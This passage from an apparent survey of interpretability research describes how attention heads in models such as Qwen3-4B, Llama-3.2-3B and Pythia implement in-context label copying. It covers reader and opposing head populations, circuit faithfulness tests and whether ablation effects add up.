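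Examples and instructions fall between these two cases. Davidson and colleagues found mostly the same instruction heads when they used longer instructions or other replacement texts, so noise is unlikely to explain most of the difference from the example heads. The exchange worked partly in one direction and poorly in the other, which suggests that the mechanisms overlap but are not the same. However, the study inserted heads without removing them, so it may have missed heads that work only together. A better test would remove the example heads when the prompt contains instructions and compare the drop in performance with the drop from removing random heads. If removing the example heads caused a much larger drop, their low scores on instructions would be misleading.

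Some of the same heads have large effects on both open-ended and multiple-choice questions, which counts against two separate mechanisms, but their outputs are not interchangeable. Patching head outputs from multiple choice into open-ended English raised the right answer's probability by up to 0.23, while patching in the opposite direction raised it by at most 0.02. Even when the same short list of heads matters in both formats, predicting the size of their effect requires knowing which format the outputs came from and which they were patched into.

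## What does a circuit look like when most of its parts are groups of heads?

A circuit should follow information from the examples to the answer, showing what each head contributes and which later components use its output. A list of important heads doesn't show this. Two earlier studies traced this flow mainly between token positions. Gao and Gao then tried to assign attention heads to every step. For most steps, they found a group of heads in which no single head is necessary.

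### Routes between positions

In *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024) proposed a three-step circuit for classifying texts such as film reviews. Each example in the prompt has a review, a colon and a label. The model first gathers the meaning of the review at the colon. Later heads copy this information to the label token. At the final colon, still later heads attend to labels whose reviews resemble the new review and copy those labels.

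Cho and colleagues tested the circuit in Llama 3 8B by cutting the attention connections for one step at a time. Average accuracy was 68.6% with four examples and 50.7% without any. Cutting all the connections from the labels to the final colon lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points, while cutting the same number of random connections had almost no effect. The labels' direct route to the answer therefore accounts for a little over half of the benefit of the examples. Cutting the connections from each colon to its label lowered accuracy by only 3.4 points, although in their account the model needs these connections to know what each label stands for. They suggest that several bypasses run alongside the main circuit. For example, at a later colon the model can reuse results it has already computed at an earlier one.

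This experiment shows that the connections matter, but not that they are enough. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) tested whether they are enough in Gemma-2 2B. They kept only selected connections between positions and replaced what passed along all the others with activations from prompts made of random words. In the simplest circuit, each output word collects information from its own input, and the final position collects information from the outputs and the query, so the examples can't influence one another. The table shows accuracy with ten examples.

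| Task | Full model | Examples kept separate | Selected circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present to past tense | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| Country to capital | 88% | 41% | 80% |
| Copying a word | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Capitalising a word | 99% | 55% | 97% |
| Person to sport | 91% | 80% | 87% |

A circuit that keeps the examples separate was enough for copying, but it lost more than half of the accuracy on capitals. The selected circuits add connections between examples where a task needs them, and they recover at least 90% of the full model's accuracy on all five tasks. The added connections mostly carry information to later examples about the kinds of words involved, such as countries and cities. They matter more when examples are ambiguous. When seven of ten past-tense examples used verbs like "put", which look the same in both tenses, the full model was right 95% of the time and the circuit with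 separate examples 56%.

These figures are for circuits whose parts are positions. Each connection kept in the circuit stays open for every head in every layer, so a circuit with few connections can still use hundreds of heads.

The two studies also differ on how the model uses the examples. In the circuit that Cho and colleagues describe, the final position attends most to examples that resemble the query. Bakalova and colleagues replaced the attention queries or keys that direct this attention with ones from other prompts for the same task, and accuracy changed by at most four points. The difference may come from the tasks. Every example in a country-capital prompt illustrates the same relation, so the model doesn't need to choose among them, whereas a classification prompt contains two or more labels and the model has to find the one that fits.

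### One prompt in Qwen3-4B

Gao and Gao studied prompts of the second type, with arbitrary labels. Suppose a prompt contains six complaints labelled "bar" and six compliments labelled "foo", in mixed order, followed by a new complaint and an arrow. The right answer is "bar".

By the time the model reaches the final arrow, each label token holds both the label and the class of the sentence before it. Gao and Gao separated the two by copying activations between prompts that differed in only one respect. Swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt changed the margin by 7.18 nats. When they copied only the values that eight strong upper-layer heads read at the label tokens, the margin moved 2.16 nats in the same direction, while copying the keys moved it slightly the other way.

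They then kept the labels the same and replaced one example's sentence with a sentence of the other class, which lowered the margin by 2.87 nats on prompts with six examples. This time, the keys of the same eight heads accounted for 0.55 nats of the drop, and the values slightly raised the margin. Replacing the sentence with a different one of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08 nats. So these heads use the class to decide where to attend, and copy the label from there.

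About twenty key-writing heads in layers 10 to 23 (of 36, counted from zero) attend from each label to the words of its sentence and put the class into the label token. The evidence for the exact list is weak, because removing six of these heads did no more damage than removing six random heads from the same layers. The evidence for the group comes from copying activations, where the top twenty heads together carried 64–92% of the effect of changing a sentence and no single head carried more than 5%.

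At the final arrow, the model also needs the class of the new sentence. Replacing that sentence, a complaint, with a compliment lowered the margin by 1.33 nats. Copying the outputs of two heads, in layers 22 and 23, reproduced 0.53 nats (40%) of this drop, while random pairs of heads from the same layers reproduced less than 0.05 nats. These two heads write the new sentence's class in a form that later heads use to search the labels.

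About ninety heads in the upper layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, do the searching. Each compares the query's class with the keys at the label positions, attends more to the positions that match, and copies the label there. Readers resemble induction heads, but they match classes instead of tokens.

The readers add little to the answer directly. On prompts with twelve examples, the average margin was 0.68 nats. Heads in the last six layers directly contributed 0.66 nats, and all heads in layers 21 to 29, where most of the readers are, contributed 0.14. The late MLPs slightly reduced the margin. But when Gao and Gao copied the outputs of twenty readers from a prompt with one class changed, they reproduced 60% of the change's full effect. By holding later components fixed, they found that roughly a quarter of the readers' effect passes through heads in the last six layers, 40% passes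 through the late MLPs, and the rest reaches the output directly. In Llama-3.2-3B, the readers seem to affect the output without going through these later components.

### When the labels repeat

Most text contains no labelled examples, so a model that copied something after every arrow would often be wrong. Qwen3-4B gave the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six. Gao and Gao attribute the improvement to a signal that at least one label has occurred twice.

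The signal changes where the readers attend. A head's attention weights always sum to one, so a reader with nothing to look up must still attend somewhere, and it mostly attends to the first token of the prompt. Sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9 detect repeated labels, and heads in layers 20 to 23 gather the output of those sixteen heads at the final arrow. The signal then reduces the readers' attention to the first token, which leaves more for the labels.

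One strong reader placed 91% of its attention on the first token when all the labels were different. Adding the signal artificially reduced this to 37% and raised the margin by 0.58 nats. But when Gao and Gao removed the signal from the queries of the twenty readers and left it everywhere else, the margin still rose by 0.43 nats. Only about a quarter of the effect therefore passed through the proposed route, or a third when the added signal was twice as strong. The sixteen detectors also explain only about half of the difference in the signal between prompts with and without repeated labels.

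To find out why a model would develop this signal, Gao and Gao trained small transformers with 3.4 million parameters on an artificial version of the task. When looking up the label always gave the right answer, the models learned the task without a repeat signal. When a prompt with no repeated labels gave no clue to the answer, the signal appeared in all four models that learned the task. This supports the idea that the signal helps a model decide when to use its examples, although Qwen3-4B's pretraining was far more varied.

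### Heads that push against the latest label

The readers attend more strongly to later examples, which by itself would favour whichever label came last. Twenty-four opposing heads in layers 22 to 34, which Gao and Gao call brakes, push against the most recent label. Removing these heads biases the model towards the last label in the prompt. Even in the intact model, the correction is imperfect. Reordering the twelve examples leaves the average margin the same but shifts the margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts.

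Removing the 24 heads also raised the average margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, while removing 24 random heads raised it by 0.22 nats. A correction for order alone probably wouldn't change the average this much, because the latest label should be right about as often as it is wrong. The heads seem to weaken copying in general. Gao and Gao compare them to heads in GPT-2 small that reduce the probability of a word that other heads are copying.

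### Small sets and populations

The steps of this circuit need very different shares of Qwen3-4B's 1,152 heads.

| Function | Heads | Share of all heads | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding the query's class | 2 | 0.2% | Small set |
| Detecting repeated labels | 16 | 1.4% | Small set |
| Writing each example's class into its label | About 20 | 1.7% | Population |
| Pushing against the latest label | 24 | 2.1% | Population |
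| Matching classes and copying labels | About 90 | 7.8% | Population |

Gao and Gao call a group of heads a population when no single member is necessary and only the group has a clear effect. The term doesn't depend on size alone, which is why sixteen heads count as a small set here and twenty as a population.

This is clearest in the readers. Removing any one of them lowers the margin by at most 0.09 nats, but removing twenty together lowers it by 0.74, about the average margin on prompts with twelve examples. Removing twenty random heads from the same layers has almost no effect. Gao and Gao attribute the large number of readers to a limit on how much any one head can add to the margin.

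In Llama-3.2-3B, the individual effects are even harder to see. Gao and Gao removed each of the 288 heads in layers 16 to 27 separately. No removal changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats, and 271 changed it by less than 0.03. When they removed the 24 heads whose individual removal had raised the margin most, all at once, the margin rose by 1.90 nats (95% interval 1.12 to 2.67), compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads.

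Any ranking of 288 noisy measurements puts some heads near the top by luck. Gao and Gao therefore measured the group's effect on new prompts, where a lucky selection should have had no effect. Removing the twenty heads that ranked as readers together also lowered the margin on new prompts, by 0.56 nats. With six examples per prompt instead of twelve, the opposing heads still had an effect (0.57 nats), but the readers' effect was too small to detect.

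Whether a step needs a few heads or many also depends on the model. In Qwen3-4B, two heads encode the query's class. SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B have no comparable pair and spread this work over many heads. The three models can therefore share an algorithm even though knowing which heads one model uses is little help in identifying the heads the others use.

### Keeping only the named heads

To test whether their circuit is faithful, Gao and Gao kept the outputs of the named heads at the final arrow and replaced those of all the other heads there. Their first set had 67 heads, which is fewer than the number of readers because it included only the twenty strongest readers.

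They then removed heads one at a time to find any they had missed, and added twelve. The resulting set of 79 heads makes up 6.9% of the model's 1,152. A later search, using prompts whose labels were meaningful words, added another 110, mainly readers and opposing heads, bringing the set to 189, or 16.4%.

The table gives the margins in nats, calculated from the changes Gao and Gao report. The symbol labels are "foo" and "bar", and the rare words are "zorp" and "quil". The replacement outputs come either from one other prompt with the same pair of labels or from an average over many such prompts.

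| Heads kept at the final arrow | Replacement for the rest | Symbol labels | Rare-word labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | None | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 named | Another prompt | 0.27 (49%) | 0.67 (59%) |
| 79 named | Average | 0.33 (60%) | 0.88 (77%) |
| 189 named | Another prompt | 1.44 (262%) | 2.40 (211%) |
| 189 named | Average | 1.48 (269%) | 2.76 (242%) |
| 189 random | Another prompt | −0.09 | 0.16 |
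| None | Another prompt | −0.14 | 0.19 |

Gao and Gao summarise the result for 79 heads as about 60% of the margin. Their figures range from 49% to 77%, all much better than those for random heads, so the named heads carry information that most other heads don't.

The percentages also depend on where the scale starts. A common formula for faithfulness, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses, first subtracts the score that remains when every component has been replaced:

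faithfulness = (circuit − nothing kept) / (full model − nothing kept)

With rare words, a margin of 0.19 nats remains even when no heads are kept at the final arrow, so the circuit shouldn't get credit for those 0.19 nats. If we use the no-heads results as the baseline, the 79 heads score 59% on symbol labels and 51% on rare words. Without this correction, the circuit seemed to do better on rare words.

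### Exceeding the model is not matching it

The 189 heads produce more than twice the margin of the intact model. A perfectly faithful circuit would score 100%, so this result is not necessarily better than 60%. Other studies have found similar overshoots. For example, *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit in Pythia-70M that scores about three and a half times as high as the full model.

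The excess in Qwen3-4B comes from opposing heads outside the named set. When Gao and Gao removed the remaining heads in layers 20 to 27, the margin rose by 0.40 nats on symbol labels and 0.99 on rare words. Removing those in layers 28 to 35 also raised it. The intact model uses these heads, so a circuit without them leaves out part of what determines the model's margin.

An invented example shows why even a score of 100% can mislead. Suppose a model's supporting heads contribute 3 nats and its opposing heads take away 2, for a margin of 1 nat. A circuit with all the supporting heads and half of the opposing ones has a margin of 2 nats, twice the model's. If we also drop a third of the supporting heads, the margin falls to 1 nat. This smaller circuit scores 100%, although it leaves out more of the heads that the model uses.

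Gao and Gao call the circuit complete in the later layers because removing the other heads there no longer lowers the margin. A circuit that lacks many opposing heads could pass this test and still fail the stricter completeness test from Wang and colleagues. Gao and Gao also say they didn't run the minimality test from that study.

The 189 heads came closer to the model on prompts with meaningful labels. Gao and Gao labelled sentences about animals "animal" and sentences about food "food", then swapped the labels. They compared the two versions to separate the part of the margin that follows the examples from the part that follows word meaning. In the intact model, the first part was 2.87 nats and the second was 2.52. With 189 heads and replacements from another prompt, the first part was only 0.16 nats lower, well within the margin of error. With averages as replacements, the first part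 was 0.97 nats too high and the second rose by 2.8 nats.

On these prompts, the original named set had kept only about a quarter of the part that follows the examples. The heads missing from that set also attend to the labels when the labels are arbitrary symbols, but in that case they hardly affect the answer. Many more heads seem able to copy "animal" than "foo", so the heads in the population depend on what the model has to copy.

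### What the test leaves untouched

These replacements all happen at the final arrow. The model processes every earlier token as usual, including the labels, where the key-writing heads store each example's class. The test can therefore show only that the named heads are enough to read this information, not to create it. The evidence for the earlier steps comes from the experiments that copied activations between prompts.

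One of the prompts with twelve examples is 149 tokens long. With 1,152 heads at each token, the model computes about 172,000 head outputs. Keeping 79 heads at the final arrow means replacing the other 1,073 outputs there, which is only 0.6% of the total. For the "Mary" circuit in GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues replaced 98.9% of the pairs of heads and positions.

The test also keeps the late MLPs, through which some of the readers' effect passes, and it keeps whole heads with all their connections to later components, not only the connections in the proposed circuit. Keeping whole heads greatly raised the accuracy of some copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues tested, but Gao and Gao don't report how much it matters for theirs.

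### How the replacement value changes the verdict

The choice of replacement value can reverse the result of such a test. When the replacements were averages over ordinary text, the named heads looked no better than random ones. Gao and Gao explain that this happened because the averages differed too much from anything the late layers normally receive.

An error by Gao and Gao shows how sensitive the test is to the choice of replacement prompt. Their data stored each list of sentences several times in a row, with different labels. At first, they took replacement outputs from the next prompt in the file, which often had the same sentences and so the same correct class. On symbol labels, this made the 79 heads seem to exceed the intact margin by 0.49 nats, but with a properly matched prompt they fell 0.28 nats short. On the prompts with meaningful words, the next prompt had its labels swapped,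 so the same error made the circuit look worse.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) had already found this fragility in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, which retested several published circuits, including the one for "Mary", which originally scored 87%. Its median score rose well above 100% when they replaced connections instead of whole heads and kept the restriction to specific token positions. Scores fell when they replaced outputs outside the circuit's heads at every position, and also when they used activations from another prompt instead of averages.

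The score also depended on whether averaging came before or after division. The original method divided the circuit's average result by the model's average result. When Miller and colleagues instead calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged the percentages, the score was much higher. That average also hid large differences between prompts, including a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Such scores can occur when the full model's result on a prompt is close to zero, because the circuit's result is divided by it.

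The value used to replace a connection partly determines which task the circuit has to perform. Miller and colleagues illustrated this with a tiny transformer whose exact program they knew. It calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x, which requires each character's position. The positions are the same in every input of the same length, so replacing the connection's value with its value from another input preserves this information, and the connection looks unnecessary. Replacing the value with zero destroys the information, and the connection becomes essential. Both results are correct, but only the second test requires the circuit to supply the positions itself.

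The same applies to "foo" and "bar". If the replacement comes from another prompt with the same labels, it still carries the information that the answer should be one of these two words. The heads that narrow the answer to a label can then be left out of the circuit without affecting the margin. The test measures only the choice between the two labels, so a circuit that passes it might be unable to produce either label on a less similar prompt.

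More recent work has also found that results depend on what replaces the original activations. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) mainly tests circuits by replacing activations with those from a second prompt. When it used averages instead, circuits for a Python documentation task scored 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, but still 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a stricter standard, in which an irrelevant component must be replaceable with any value it takes on ordinary text. In early experiments, this standard was much harder to meet than a test with averages.

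### From 0.6 to 8 billion parameters

Gao and Gao looked for the same types of heads in four sizes of Qwen3. They removed heads in the upper layers one at a time. They counted a head as a reader if removing it lowered the margin and as an opposing head if removing it raised the margin, in either case only if the 95% interval excluded zero. The last row shows the margin when labels such as "animal" and "food" are swapped, so that the examples contradict the words' meanings.

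| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads tested | 288 | 288 | 640 | 640 |
| Readers | 70 | 48 | 89 | 103 |
| Opposing heads | 13 | 13 | 56 | 32 |
| Largest reader, share of intact margin | 22% | 18% | 18% | 15% |
| Margin with exchanged words | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |

All four models have readers, but the strongest reader has a smaller relative effect in the 8-billion-parameter model than in the smallest model. This suggests that larger models spread the work across more heads. The counts of opposing heads are less certain. Even if no head had any effect, about 2.5% of the intervals would lie entirely above zero by chance, which is 7 of 288 heads or 16 of 640. The 13 opposing heads in each of the two smaller models are not far above the number expected by chance.

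The repeat signal also exists in models of every size. Adding it to prompts with no repeated labels raised the margin by 1.75 nats in the smallest model and 1.11 in the largest. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the effect was only 0.25 nats and could have been zero, but doubling the added signal had a clear effect.

The margin with exchanged words rises with size because the part that follows the examples grows faster than the part that follows word meaning. In the smallest model, the two parts nearly cancel. Gao and Gao link this change to opposing heads that suppress the words' usual meaning. The summed effect of these heads rises from 1.7 nats in the smallest model to 4.0 nats in the largest. The two trends are consistent, but a comparison of four models from one family can't establish that one causes the other. Strengthening or weakening these heads by different amounts within a single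 model would test this more directly.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, left much of the circuit usable. Gao and Gao took the 189 heads from the base version of Qwen3-4B and tested them in the instruction-tuned version without repeating the search. On arbitrary labels, these heads alone produced an average margin at least as large as the intact model's, and removing them did as much damage as removing every head at the final arrow. On meaningful words, they kept 79% of the part of the margin that follows the examples, while a random set of heads kept almost none.

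The margins had changed much more. The part that follows the examples and the part that follows word meaning were both about 2.5 times as large as in the base model. Heads outside the set of 189 also suppressed word meaning more strongly. The same heads can therefore remain useful after further training, even when the effects measured in the base model no longer give the right magnitudes. This result comes from one model, so other training methods might change the circuit more.

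### How far the account extends

The full account covers prompts with two classes, short sentences and at most twelve examples, in three base models of three to four billion parameters. Gao and Gao exclude written instructions, long answers and tasks that require the model to distinguish many classes. Their circuit may also not apply to naming capitals or antonyms, where the model must produce a word that isn't in the prompt instead of copying a label from it.

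The named sets are not especially small within this range. With the heads for meaningful words included, they contain 163 of 672 heads (24%) in Llama-3.2-3B and 122 of 576 (21%) in SmolLM3-3B, compared with 16.4% in Qwen3-4B.

No other group appears to have repeated these experiments. The same researchers found the agreement between the three models, using the same types of prompts and tests. They counted a step as replicated if an intervention had an effect in the same direction, with an interval that excluded zero and a matched control that showed no clear effect. The effects could differ in size by up to a factor of three.

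## Why do many weak heads share the work, and do their effects add up?

Qwen3-4B depends on its roughly ninety readers as a group, but removing any one of them lowers the margin by at most 0.09 nats. Gao and Gao considered two reasons why a model might need so many. A single reader might be bad at identifying which examples match the new sentence, or it might separate the classes but write too little to the residual stream. They favour the second explanation and support it with a short calculation.

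### How much one head can write

Suppose a head places a share m of its attention on the labels that match the new sentence. The value vectors for "foo" and "bar" differ by Δv, and the head's weight matrix W turns this difference into the vector WΔv. The part of the head's output that depends on the label is then m times WΔv. Its direct contribution to the margin is the dot product of this vector with w, the direction that the output layer uses to favour the right label, divided by the common scale factor ρ. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

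direct contribution ≤ m |WΔv| |w| / ρ

If this limit is at most β for every head, n heads can contribute at most nβ. A margin M that comes from the heads' direct contributions therefore needs at least M/β heads.

Gao and Gao measured direct contributions in Qwen3-4B and found that no head contributed more than 0.2 nats. With that limit per head (β = 0.2), it takes at least seven heads to produce a margin of 1.3 nats, because 1.3/0.2 = 6.5.

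The 1.3 nats is how much the margin changes when the new sentence is replaced with one of the other class. A change of this size needs fewer heads than a margin of the same size, because a head's contribution can change sign between the two prompts. A head that adds 0.2 nats on one prompt and subtracts 0.2 on the other contributes 0.4 nats to the change, so four such heads would be enough (1.3/0.4 = 3.25). The average margin on the unchanged prompts was only 0.68 nats, which also needs at least four heads at 0.2 nats each.

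The model uses far more heads than this minimum. Two heads at the limit could supply half the change, but Gao and Gao needed 14 to reach half and 46 to reach 80%. The top 14 therefore contribute about 0.05 nats each on average, and the next 32 about 0.01. Most heads write much less than 0.2 nats, so the limit can explain why the model needs several heads but not why it uses dozens.

Another weakness of the argument is that 0.2 is the largest contribution that Gao and Gao observed. It shows that the heads write little, but their weights may allow them to write more.

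The limit also applies only to direct contributions. Copying the outputs of the two heads that encode the new sentence's class moved the margin by 0.53 nats, but only 0.01 nats remained when Gao and Gao prevented later heads and MLPs from responding. A head that contributes almost nothing directly to the answer can therefore have a large effect through later components. Most of the readers' effect in this model is also indirect, so a limit on direct contributions can't fully explain why there are ninety readers.

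Gao and Gao predicted from their argument that removing the seven largest direct contributors in the last six layers would lower the 0.68-nat margin by 0.3 to 0.5 nats. The margin fell by 0.16 nats, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.56 to a gain of 0.24. They call this result weak support.

### Three strong readers cannot replace seventeen

If the readers differ only in strength, amplifying a few should make up for losing the rest. Gao and Gao scaled the outputs of three strong readers at the final arrow, with and without the other seventeen of the twenty strongest. The table gives the change in margin in nats.

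| Intervention | Rare-word labels | Symbol labels |
|---|---|---|
| Double three readers | +0.40 | +0.25 |
| Double three random heads | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| Remove the other seventeen readers | −0.89 | −0.50 |
| Remove the seventeen and multiply the three by four | −0.46 | −0.44 |

Doubling the output of the three readers helped, so the model can use a stronger signal from them. But when the other seventeen readers were missing, multiplying the three readers' output by four recovered only about half of the loss on rare words and an eighth of the loss on symbols. Multiplying it by eight made things worse and also lowered the margin when all the readers were present.

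We should expect some shortfall even if the readers' effects simply add up. With twenty equal readers, three at four times their normal strength would have the same effect as twelve at normal strength. That would replace nine of the missing seventeen, or 53%. The result for rare words is close to 53%, although three strong readers should have done better than three average ones. The result for symbols is far lower.

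Gao and Gao conclude that the other readers carry information that these three lack. The amplified outputs may also have been too different from what the later layers normally receive. Amplifying all twenty readers slightly, to match the total strength of three readers at four times their normal output, would help distinguish the two explanations.

The result is also a reason to reconsider whether a single reader's signal is clear enough. A reader's attention score, before it is converted to a weight, is 0.2 to 0.4 nats higher for labels of the matching class, while scores for individual labels vary by about 0.5 nats. Gao and Gao point out that one reader can therefore separate the classes weakly, but a weak signal is itself a reason to combine heads. If the variation is independent noise and each class has six labels, the difference between the two class averages has a standard error of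 about 0.29 nats, which is as large as the signal. Averaging twenty readers with independent errors would reduce the standard error to about 0.06 nats. Combining readers would help much less if they make the same errors.

Work may also need to be spread over layers. In SmolLM3-3B, Gao and Gao added the direction that marks an example's class to the label tokens, on 144 prompts for tasks the model couldn't learn from its examples. Adding it at one layer raised the margin by 0.37 nats, while splitting the same total over four layers raised it by 0.56. Doubling the total reduced the single-layer gain to 0.20 nats and increased the four-layer gain to 0.69. They suggest that each layer reads and reshapes what the previous ones wrote, so one large addition can't replace several small ones. This evidence concerns the heads that write classes into the labels, but the same could be true of the heads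 that read them.

### Small models that need only one or two heads

Gao and Gao trained small transformers from scratch, each with four layers of eight heads. These models answered with a margin of about 10 nats, far larger than Qwen3-4B's, and only one or two heads in the last layer acted as readers. If those heads account for most of the margin, each must move it by several nats, so a limit of 0.2 nats does not apply to transformers in general.

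Gao and Gao explain that a single head in such a small model can write enough for the whole answer. This leaves the question of why heads in pretrained models write so little. One possibility is that they have to work on every kind of text, where strongly promoting a label would often be a mistake, whereas the small models were trained only on a labelling task with 48 word tokens and 32 labels. Gao and Gao leave open why training spread the work over so many heads.

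The researchers also set the weights of a three-layer model by hand and capped each reader's output. The margin was 0.16 nats with one reader, 0.49 with three, 1.25 with eight and 2.53 with twenty. It grew almost in proportion to the number of readers up to eight, then a little more slowly. This confirms that a cap on output can make many readers necessary, but the researchers imposed the cap themselves, so the result isn't evidence that Qwen3-4B has such a cap.

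Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, also found sparse circuits in models trained from scratch. Their two-layer transformers read sequences in which each item is one of ten states, and the probability of each state depends only on the one before it. The researchers varied how many sets of transition probabilities the training data contained. With few sets, the models memorised them and used the context to identify which one applied, but with many, they learned to estimate the probabilities from the context.

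The second solution is an induction circuit that uses the attention blocks of both layers. Gibson and colleagues traced it by replacing the signal along one connection at a time with its average and measuring how much the prediction changed. Models restricted to slightly altered versions of the traced circuits kept much of their performance. But the circuits' parts are whole attention blocks and MLPs, so they don't show how heads within a block would share the work. Both studies show that a model with one narrow task can learn from context using very few parts.

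### Supporting and opposing heads in Pythia

In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Han-yu Wang tested whether the effects of heads add up by comparing the effect of removing two groups of heads together with the effects of removing each group separately. The study used Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters.

Each prompt gives four pairs of numbers from 0 to 7 with their labels, then a new pair to label. For example, the labelled pairs might be "3,5,A", "1,2,B", "4,5,A" and "2,3,B", followed by "6,3,". If the rule is that pairs summing to more than 7 get the label A, the right answer is "A". In one family of rules, which the paper calls hierarchical, the label depends on whether the first number exceeds 3, the second exceeds 3, the sum exceeds 7, or the two numbers are equal. In the other, called modular, it depends on whether the sum is divisible by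 2, 3, 5 or 7.

Wang first looked for heads whose direct contribution depended on the labels in the examples, then added those with the largest contributions of any kind. This gave 20 to 30 candidates for each combination of model and rule family. Wang then used pairs of prompts with the same query but different rules, and measured how far each head's direct path to the output moved the margin towards its value under the original rule. A head counted as supporting if it supplied at least 5% of the difference in margin between the two prompts, and as opposing if it worked against that difference by at least 5%. The six combinations gave 54 supporting and 27 opposing roles, and a head could have a role in both rule families.

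These selection criteria differ from the score that Todd and colleagues used. Despite the paper's title, it is unclear how many of the candidates would count as function-vector heads under the original definition.

With the groups fixed, Wang removed them on 500 new prompts per combination. The table gives the change in margin, in nats, when the groups' outputs were set to zero and, in the last two columns, when they were replaced with averages over the task. The sums are calculated from the separate effects.

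| Rules and model | Supporting removed | Opposing removed | Sum | Both removed | Sum (averages) | Both removed (averages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | +0.04 | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| Hierarchical, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.40 | −0.43 | −0.17 | −0.34 |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.17 | −0.13 | −0.15 | −0.24 |
| Modular, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.23 | −0.14 | −0.19 | −0.23 |
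| Modular, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.79 | −0.78 | −0.14 | −0.25 |
| Modular, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.36 | −0.38 | −0.26 | −0.26 |

Removing the supporting heads always lowered the margin, and removing the opposing heads always raised it. When heads were replaced with zeros, the effect of removing both groups together was within 0.09 nats of the sum of their separate effects in every case. In the smallest model on the hierarchical rules, the separate effects were −0.25 and +0.29 nats, which almost cancelled. Someone who only removed both groups together would have found little effect and might have concluded that none of the 14 heads mattered.

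The cancellation was less exact in further tests. On five other selections of prompts, the joint effect was between −0.05 and −0.07 nats. With averages as replacements, it was −0.17 nats. Also with averages, the gap between the sum and the joint effect reached 0.17 nats on the same rules in the 1-billion-parameter model. Near-additivity therefore depends partly on how the researcher removes the heads. The gaps can also be large compared with the effects. In the 410-million-parameter model on the modular rules, the sum differs by about 0.08 nats from a joint effect of −0.14 nats.

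The test covers two groups of heads, so it can't show whether the effects of individual heads add up within a group. The models could also barely do the tasks, with accuracy between 54.6% and 60.8% when there were two possible answers. Removing the opposing heads raised accuracy on these prompts by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

### The same head can change sides

The opposing heads seem to respond to the examples' content. They attend less to the labels than supporting heads do, and more to the commas and spaces. Yet for 20 of the 27 opposing roles, most of the contribution came from the examples and the query. Wang took the strongest opposing head in each combination, kept its attention weights fixed and shuffled the value vectors they applied to. This removed 52–83% of the head's opposing contribution, which wouldn't happen if the head wrote the same thing regardless of content.

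Both groups of heads kept the direction of their effect across the two rule families at every model size, but some reversed on other tasks. Wang took the heads that opposed the right answer on the hierarchical rules in the 410-million-parameter model and removed them on antonym prompts. The right antonym's logit fell by 1.56 nats, so these heads supported the answer on that task. On prompts about capitals, removing them still raised the right answer's logit. The strongest opposing head in that model also reversed on antonyms, but removing it alone lowered the logit by only 0.07 nats, and it had almost no effect on capitals.

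A head therefore can't have one fixed contribution across all tasks. Ranking heads by the size of their effects doesn't solve this problem. Wang selected the 20 heads with the largest effects for each model. On the hierarchical rules, these included 64% of the opposing heads but only 4% of the supporting heads. On the modular rules, they included 8% of the opposing heads and 59% of the supporting heads. A list selected this way could consist mainly of heads that help or heads that hinder, and the size of the effects wouldn't show which.

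### When removal effects don't add up

Unlike direct contributions, the effects of removing heads need not add up, because later components change their outputs when an earlier head is removed. Olsson and colleagues warned that a model's in-context learning isn't the sum of the reductions caused by removing each head.

Removing two heads together raises the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects if they can replace each other, but by less if they work in sequence. Suppose one head collects the label and a later head passes it on, and removing either raises the loss by 0.4 nats. Removing both also raises it by 0.4 nats, not 0.8, because the second head has nothing to pass on once the first is gone. A large group can contain both kinds of interaction, and they can offset each other, so a joint effect close to the sum is useful for prediction but doesn't prove that the heads work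 independently.

Gao and Gao found that the effects of removing heads in layers 22 and 23 of Qwen3-4B clearly did not add up. They tested the heads in these layers that were not yet in their circuit. On prompts with rare-word labels, the effects of removing each head separately summed to −0.01 nats, because some removals raised the margin and others lowered it. Removing all these heads together lowered the margin by 0.36 nats. The removals that had raised the margin on their own no longer did so once the other heads were gone. On prompts with symbol labels, the separate effects summed to −0.08 nats, and the joint effect was −0.19 nats.

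This result may differ from the Pythia result because the heads were chosen differently. Wang selected heads for their direct effect on the output, and direct effects add up. Layers 22 and 23 of Qwen3-4B prepare information for the readers, so their effects pass through many later components. Comparing a group of heads that act directly with a group that act indirectly in the same model would test this explanation.

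Later MLPs also partly cancel some changes. When Gao and Gao kept the late MLPs at their original values, the effect of copying the two class-encoding heads rose from 0.53 to 0.66 nats, so the MLPs had been cancelling about a fifth of the effect. Adding up the heads' outputs would overestimate the change in the answer unless the calculation included this cancellation.

### Adding up examples instead of heads

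A function vector is by definition a sum over heads, but we can also ask whether it is a sum over examples. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Entang Wang and colleagues tested this in six Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They calculated a separate function vector v for each prompt. They then ran the prompt again for each example i, allowing the last token to attend only to that example and the query, which gave a vector v(i). Finally, they looked for weights such that

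v ≈ w(1) v(1) + w(2) v(2) + … + w(n) v(n)

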